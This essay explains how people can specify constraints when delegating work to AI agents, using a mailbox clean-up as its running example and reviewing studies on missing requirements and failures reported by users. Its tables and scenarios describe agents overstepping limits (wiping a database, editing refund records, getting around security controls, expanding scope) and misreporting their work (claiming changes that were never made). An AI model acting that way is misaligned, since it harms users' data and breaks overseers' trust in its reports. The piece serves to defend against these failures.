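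Nobody appears to have tested this by giving one assistant the two roles and comparing the limits people set. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that few of the studies it reviewed directly varied how human an AI seemed, so the effect of that framing is hard to estimate. Nadella's essay is an argument rather than an experiment, and Microsoft, which he runs, sells software to the kind of companies the essay advises.

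The insider view draws attention to access and misconduct, so it can also lead users to overlook ordinary mistakes. An assistant restricted to the Promotions folder could still delete a misfiled notice from the landlord, so the user still has to say which messages matter. Strict controls also take work to run. A company can pay a security team to review logs and update permissions, while a person at home has only the settings the provider offers and whatever time they can spare.

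## Finding missing constraints before the assistant starts

An enforced permission blocks only what someone has thought to block. A mailbox owner who has never imagined the assistant unsubscribing from mailing lists won't forbid that or turn off the permission. Thinking harder before sending the request helps a little, but people often don't know everything a task requires, and they don't easily recall failures they have experienced. Most remedies researchers have proposed give people something concrete to react to.

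### Why it is risky to start and wait for questions

Instead of looking for missing constraints, a user could start the assistant and let it ask about anything unclear. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when part of a task description is vague or missing. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting access rights for a folder. Each task had one complete description and others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. Five models attempted every version in four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs.

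With complete descriptions, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and obeyed the constraints in 98.7%. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often (77.5%) but obeyed the unstated constraints in only 4.7% of runs, and no run both finished the task and obeyed them. When the goal was missing, agents finished in only 13.8% of runs. Users will therefore usually notice if they forget to state the goal, but if they forget a constraint, they will probably receive finished work that violates it.

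The agents seldom asked about missing constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated that even if every agent that asked a question had then done as well as with a complete description, compliance would have been only 9.4%. The researchers had given the agents tools that broke the hidden rules, so the results don't show how often ordinary tasks go wrong.

Compliance was 46.6% with a vague constraint, much higher than with none. A mailbox owner who can't define "important" may therefore still benefit from writing "be careful with anything important".

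Users also can't state a requirement they don't know about. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and its owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The records show that most timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The owner could learn this from the records but might never guess it.

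Of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions, 52% could have been inferred from the project. Agents are not yet good at inferring them. On 64 tasks built around such missing requirements, eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with a partial instruction than with a full one, and making the agent plan first did not eliminate the difference.

Telling the model to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs raised scores by 16 to 34 points, though the comparison was with a model told to infer nothing, so the gain over an ordinary prompt may be smaller. A mailbox owner could similarly add "look for signs that I would want to keep a message". The other 48% of the later requirements were not in the project, so the user would still have had to supply them.

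### Failures people recognise but do not recall

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected users' accounts of failures for *Babysitting AI Agents*. They define a delegation failure as an agent doing a task differently from how the user expects it to be done, even if the result is good. An agent being unable to solve a problem doesn't count.

The team gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read a sample, used a language model to look for kinds of failure they had missed, and arrived at 23 kinds. A classifier then found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. These were the six largest kinds:

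| Kind of failure | What the agent does | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the expected or agreed procedure | 11.5% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Gives a false account of what it did | 10.3% |
| Resource inefficiency | Uses far more time or money than the task needs | 9.1% |
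| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Does work outside the task | 7.5% |

Over the 18 months, the group of failures that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31.4% of reports to 20.7%. The share of failures to stop or to manage resources rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Because these are shares, the number of complaints about ignored instructions could still have risen. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models now follow instructions better and that users give them bigger jobs. If so, time and spending limits matter more than they did in early 2025.

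Reddit posts are better evidence of the variety of failures than of their frequency. People tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences, the largest communities were about coding, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures in a hand-checked sample. Exposure of private information made up 2.5% of the instances, which is not an estimate of a mailbox owner's risk of it.

In July and August 2026, the team surveyed 73 people who used agents often, nearly half of them software engineers. The survey first asked them to think of a task they had given an agent and say whether anything had gone wrong. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Each person then read about five kinds of failure, each with a short scenario, and said whether they had experienced it. For every one of the 23 kinds, at least one person said they had.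 On average, people said they had experienced between two and three of the five they read about.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the opening question covered only one occasion. People may also have left out failures they thought trivial. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery and apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Still, how often people recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many had experienced it, so the first danger that comes to mind is not a reliable way to judge which limits a task needs.

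The kinds of failure that people rated as more severe also tended to be rated as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). Examples include getting around a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and giving a false account of the work. These were ratings, not tests of what people noticed, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. People also can't report failures they didn't notice. But if the pattern holds, users who learn from experience which constraints to set will tend to learn the ones that prevent less serious failures first.

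### Failure scenarios as a checklist

Users could also treat the same scenarios as a checklist. They would read a short account of something going wrong, ask whether it could happen in their own task, and add a constraint if it could. Mittal and colleagues used scenarios to help people remember and judge failures, but did not test whether reading the scenarios improves users' instructions.

The scenarios come from a language model that worked from real reports, and the researchers checked them. Six are easy to apply to a mailbox:

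| What happened in the scenario | Question for the mailbox owner |
|---|---|
| An agent asked to make small code changes also published them | Which actions must wait for me? |
| An agent wiped a live database after describing the clean-up as optional | What could I still recover if it ignored our plan? |
| When a payment service stopped accepting its requests, an agent edited the refund records, so no refunds went out | What should it do if its usual method fails? |
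| An agent "thought" for half an hour and used up a day's allowance | When should it stop? |
| An agent reported updating three files that had not changed | How will I check what it did? |
| An agent extracting text from a contract included a stranger's address | What may it read, and where may that information go? |

Some of these questions lead to better safeguards than another instruction in the prompt. Ignored instructions and departures from the expected procedure together made up about a quarter of the Reddit instances. Writing more instructions is a weak defence against an agent that doesn't follow them. A mailbox owner who has read about the wiped database should block deletion or keep a copy of the mail.

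People often choose the weaker remedy of changing their instructions. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants what they would change in the long term, 36% of the changes were to instructions. Participants who had experienced a failure were more likely to change their instructions or check the work, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to change permissions. One experienced user threw away an agent's unwanted code changes and redid the work by hand. After that, the user spelled out the scope of each task and reviewed every change "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

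The checklist may miss the failures that matter most when an assistant handles email, because it draws on failures that people noticed and posted about, mostly while coding. The assistant also can't learn from the checklist that its user is in a dispute with the landlord.

### Rough drafts and small test runs

A user who can't list every constraint may still spot a problem in a draft. Petridis and colleagues propose that before starting a long project, an AI should produce rough drafts, such as an outline or a finished sample, so the user can correct whatever looks wrong. For a literature review, an outline would show whether the AI had understood the scope, and one finished paragraph would show the level of detail. For the mailbox, a draft could list 20 messages the assistant would remove and 20 it would keep.

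Petridis and colleagues also propose a test run, in which the AI completes a small version of the whole task. A literature review might begin with only a few papers, and the user might discover that the AI can't open an important library or that it skips a step they had assumed it would take. Mittal and colleagues suggest a similar interactive "dry-run" that previews the work from start to finish.

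Neither team has tested its proposal, and Petridis and colleagues describe theirs as design ideas that nobody has yet built or evaluated. The survey offers some indirect support, since people recognised many more kinds of failure than they had named unprompted.

In a mailbox test, a random sample of 20 messages would probably contain only shop offers, so the owner should include some difficult cases, such as a letter from the landlord, a receipt for something still under warranty and a newsletter worth keeping. The test should also use copies, or an assistant that can't delete anything.

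A small test can't reveal problems that appear only in a large job, as the Meta researcher found when she moved on from her test inbox. After a successful test, a batch of 100 messages would be a safer next step than the whole mailbox.

Petridis and colleagues' third proposal is for points that neither a draft nor a test settles. Before starting, the AI would suggest milestones and likely ambiguities, and the user would choose which ones should make it check in. While waiting for the user's answer at one of these points, the AI could prepare the alternatives. For example, a mailbox assistant unsure whether to include old receipts could prepare one list with them and one without.

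### Training in writing requirements

The best-tested remedy is training people to notice what they have left out. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 30 people who had little experience of writing complex prompts. Participants studied examples of a working application, such as a travel adviser or a game of noughts and crosses, and wrote a prompt to make a language model reproduce it.

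Between the first and last tests, half of the group practised describing requirements for 40 minutes. A chatbot compared each description with an expert's list and hinted at whatever was missing or wrong. If someone forgot the title of a game, for example, it might ask what was at the top of the board. The system could also build a flawed program from a vague requirement. Given "Use keys to move pieces", it might produce a version of Tetris in which the pieces could move upwards. The other half watched a tutorial on prompt writing and practised with ChatGPT.

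The score combined how completely and correctly people described the requirements with how well the resulting application worked. People who practised requirements improved by 19.1 percentage points, from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the comparison group improved by 0.7 points. After training, they missed an average of 3.2 requirements each, down from 5.6, but the number of incorrect requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7.

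Software did not remove the need for training. When Ma and colleagues ran the comparison group's prompts through a popular tool that rewrites prompts, the group gained only 7.3 points. The tool added some common requirements, but it never added the unusual requirement to cross out the winning squares unless the user had asked for it (0 of 51 cases). A newer model, o3-mini, widened the gap between the groups because it followed the stated requirements more closely. Asking an AI to improve a prompt may therefore help with generic safeguards, but it is unlikely to add a rule specific to one user's situation, such as one about their landlord.

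The trial is strong evidence that people can learn to omit fewer requirements, at least for about an hour. It is weaker evidence about constraints on agents, because most of the requirements described features of an application and no participant gave an assistant the power to delete or send things. Participants also had an example of what they wanted, whereas a mailbox owner has to imagine both the result and the ways of reaching it. Even after training, the average score was only 41%, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement lasted.

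### A plainer-sounding assistant

If human-sounding language encourages people to expect human judgement, removing it might make them more careful. Miller gave Claude seven standing rules, which prohibit first-person language, emotion, pleasantries, hedging, preferences, references to earlier conversation and conversational framing. Instead of "I've fixed the bug", the assistant might write "Applied patch to line 42", which doesn't imply that it has checked the result.

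An automatic count found no rule violations in 93.1% of the restricted conversations, and the output was 49% shorter. Miller did not test whether the shorter output was as good, so the rules may have removed useful warnings along with the chatter.

Nobody has tested whether the plainer text makes users write more constraints, and there are reasons to doubt it. It might move users from the person view to the tool view, where they overlook different constraints, and they could give shorter instructions to a terse assistant. The rules look more useful for reports about finished work. Unlike "All tidy now!", a report of "40 messages moved, 3 not classified" gives the mailbox owner something to check.

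### Writing the task three times

Users leave out different constraints depending on whether they see an assistant as a tool, an agent or a person. A user can look for the missing ones by writing the same request from each view and comparing the three versions. This procedure combines research on mental models and delegation in a new way, and nobody has tested it.

1. Write for a tool that does exactly what the words specify. This exposes undefined terms, such as "old".
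2. Write for an agent that will use any available method to reach the goal. This exposes side effects to rule out, and the need for a budget and a stopping point.
3. Write for a capable colleague who started this morning. This exposes the reason for the task and the background that an established colleague would know.
4. Compare the versions. For every line that one version has and another lacks, ask whether the reason for leaving it out holds for the real assistant.
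5. Read a few failure scenarios to find limits that all three versions missed.
6. Decide which limits software should enforce.

The colleague has to be new because a long-serving secretary would already know about the landlord. Starting each version from a blank page also helps, because copying one version into the next could carry over the same gaps.

For the mailbox, the three versions might look like this:

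| Written for | Request |
|---|---|
| A tool | Move all messages in Promotions from before 1 January 2025 to the trash. |
| An agent | Remove old mail I no longer need. Do not delete anything permanently, send anything, unsubscribe from anything or open mail from my doctor. Move no more than 500 messages, then stop. |
| A new colleague | I can't find anything because of years of shop offers. I'm in a dispute with my landlord, so keep anything about my flat, including mail from the letting agent. Show me what you plan to remove, and ask if you're unsure. |

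Only the tool version defines "old" and names a folder. The agent version is the only one that rules out unsubscribing and sets a maximum number of messages. The colleague version adds the dispute and the request for a preview.

It also changes the task. The owner wants to find current mail more easily, and moving the old offers to a separate folder would achieve that just as well as putting them in the trash and would be much easier to undo. None of the three versions covers what to do if the assistant gets stuck or how to check its report, so those lines come from the failure scenarios.

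### The combined mailbox specification

| Instruction | Found by | Enforced permission needed? |
|---|---|---|
| I want to find current mail more easily. I don't need to free up space. | Colleague version | No |
| Work only on messages in Promotions from before 1 January 2025. | Tool version | Yes: limit access to those messages |
| Move them to a folder called Old Offers. Do not put anything in the trash or delete it. | Comparing the versions | Yes: block the trash and deletion |
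| Do not send anything, unsubscribe from anything or change any settings. | Agent version | Yes: block sending, settings and web access |
| Do not open mail from my doctor. | Agent version | Yes: hide those messages |
| Leave anything about my flat where it is, including mail from my landlord or the letting agent. | Colleague version | No: this takes judgement |
| Before moving anything, show me a list grouped by sender and wait for my approval. | Colleague version | Yes: hold every move until I approve it |
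| Leave any message you are unsure about where it is, and list it separately. | Colleague version | No |
| Move no more than 500 messages, stop after 30 minutes of work, and do not start again unless I ask. | Agent version and scenarios | Yes: cap the messages and time, and turn off scheduled runs |
| If your usual method fails or these lines conflict, change nothing and tell me. | Scenarios | No |
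| At the end, tell me how many messages you moved and which ones you left. | Scenarios | No: I will check the folder |

The lines that need enforcement are the ones software can check without understanding the mail. Deciding whether a message concerns the flat takes judgement, so that line has to remain an instruction. The scope limit and the preview provide some protection if the assistant misjudges a message.

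Few products will offer every setting in the table. The Gmail permission that blocks permanent deletion, for example, doesn't block sending. If the assistant can't enforce the other settings, the owner can give it read-only access, ask it for the list and move the messages personally. This takes a few more minutes, but the assistant then can't move, delete or send anything.

Grouping the list by sender makes the preview easier to review. The owner could approve all the mail from one shop at once and spend more time on unfamiliar senders. Five hundred separate requests would encourage the owner to approve everything out of habit, as experienced users already report doing.

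### What a longer specification costs

The combined specification has almost 160 words, compared with five in "clear out my old mail". Suppose the whole exercise takes 15 minutes. In the earlier example of when a constraint is worth writing, the user had a 3% chance of losing an important message, which would take up 500 minutes. That is an expected loss of 15 minutes, so even if the exercise removed the entire risk, it would save only as much time as it took for a single clear-out.

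The exercise is worthwhile when the possible loss is larger or the user can reuse the result. If the owner clears out the mailbox every month and the risk stays the same, the expected loss over a year is 180 minutes. Halving that risk would save 90 minutes, minus the time spent reviewing the lists. Most of the lines would also suit other mailbox tasks, so the owner could save them and add only the goal and dates for each task.

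More lines also create more chances for conflict. "Work only on messages in Promotions from before 1 January 2025" conflicts with "leave anything about my flat" if an old furniture offer mentions flats. The 30-minute limit counts only time spent working, so that the task doesn't end while the owner is at lunch and the list is waiting for approval. Under the specification, the assistant changes nothing when lines conflict, because leaving a message where it is does little harm here. A task with a deadline, such as paying a bill, would need a different default.

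Long instructions can also hide the lines that matter most. Huang and colleagues recommend stating the permitted actions and data access first, then the required result, then the inputs, though they did not test that order. Enforced permissions can shorten instructions, since an assistant that can't send messages doesn't need a paragraph about which messages it may send.

For many requests, none of this is worthwhile. Someone who asks for a newsletter summary can read the result and ask again. Writing three versions makes more sense when the assistant can do something irreversible or visible to others, or when it will work for a long time without supervision.
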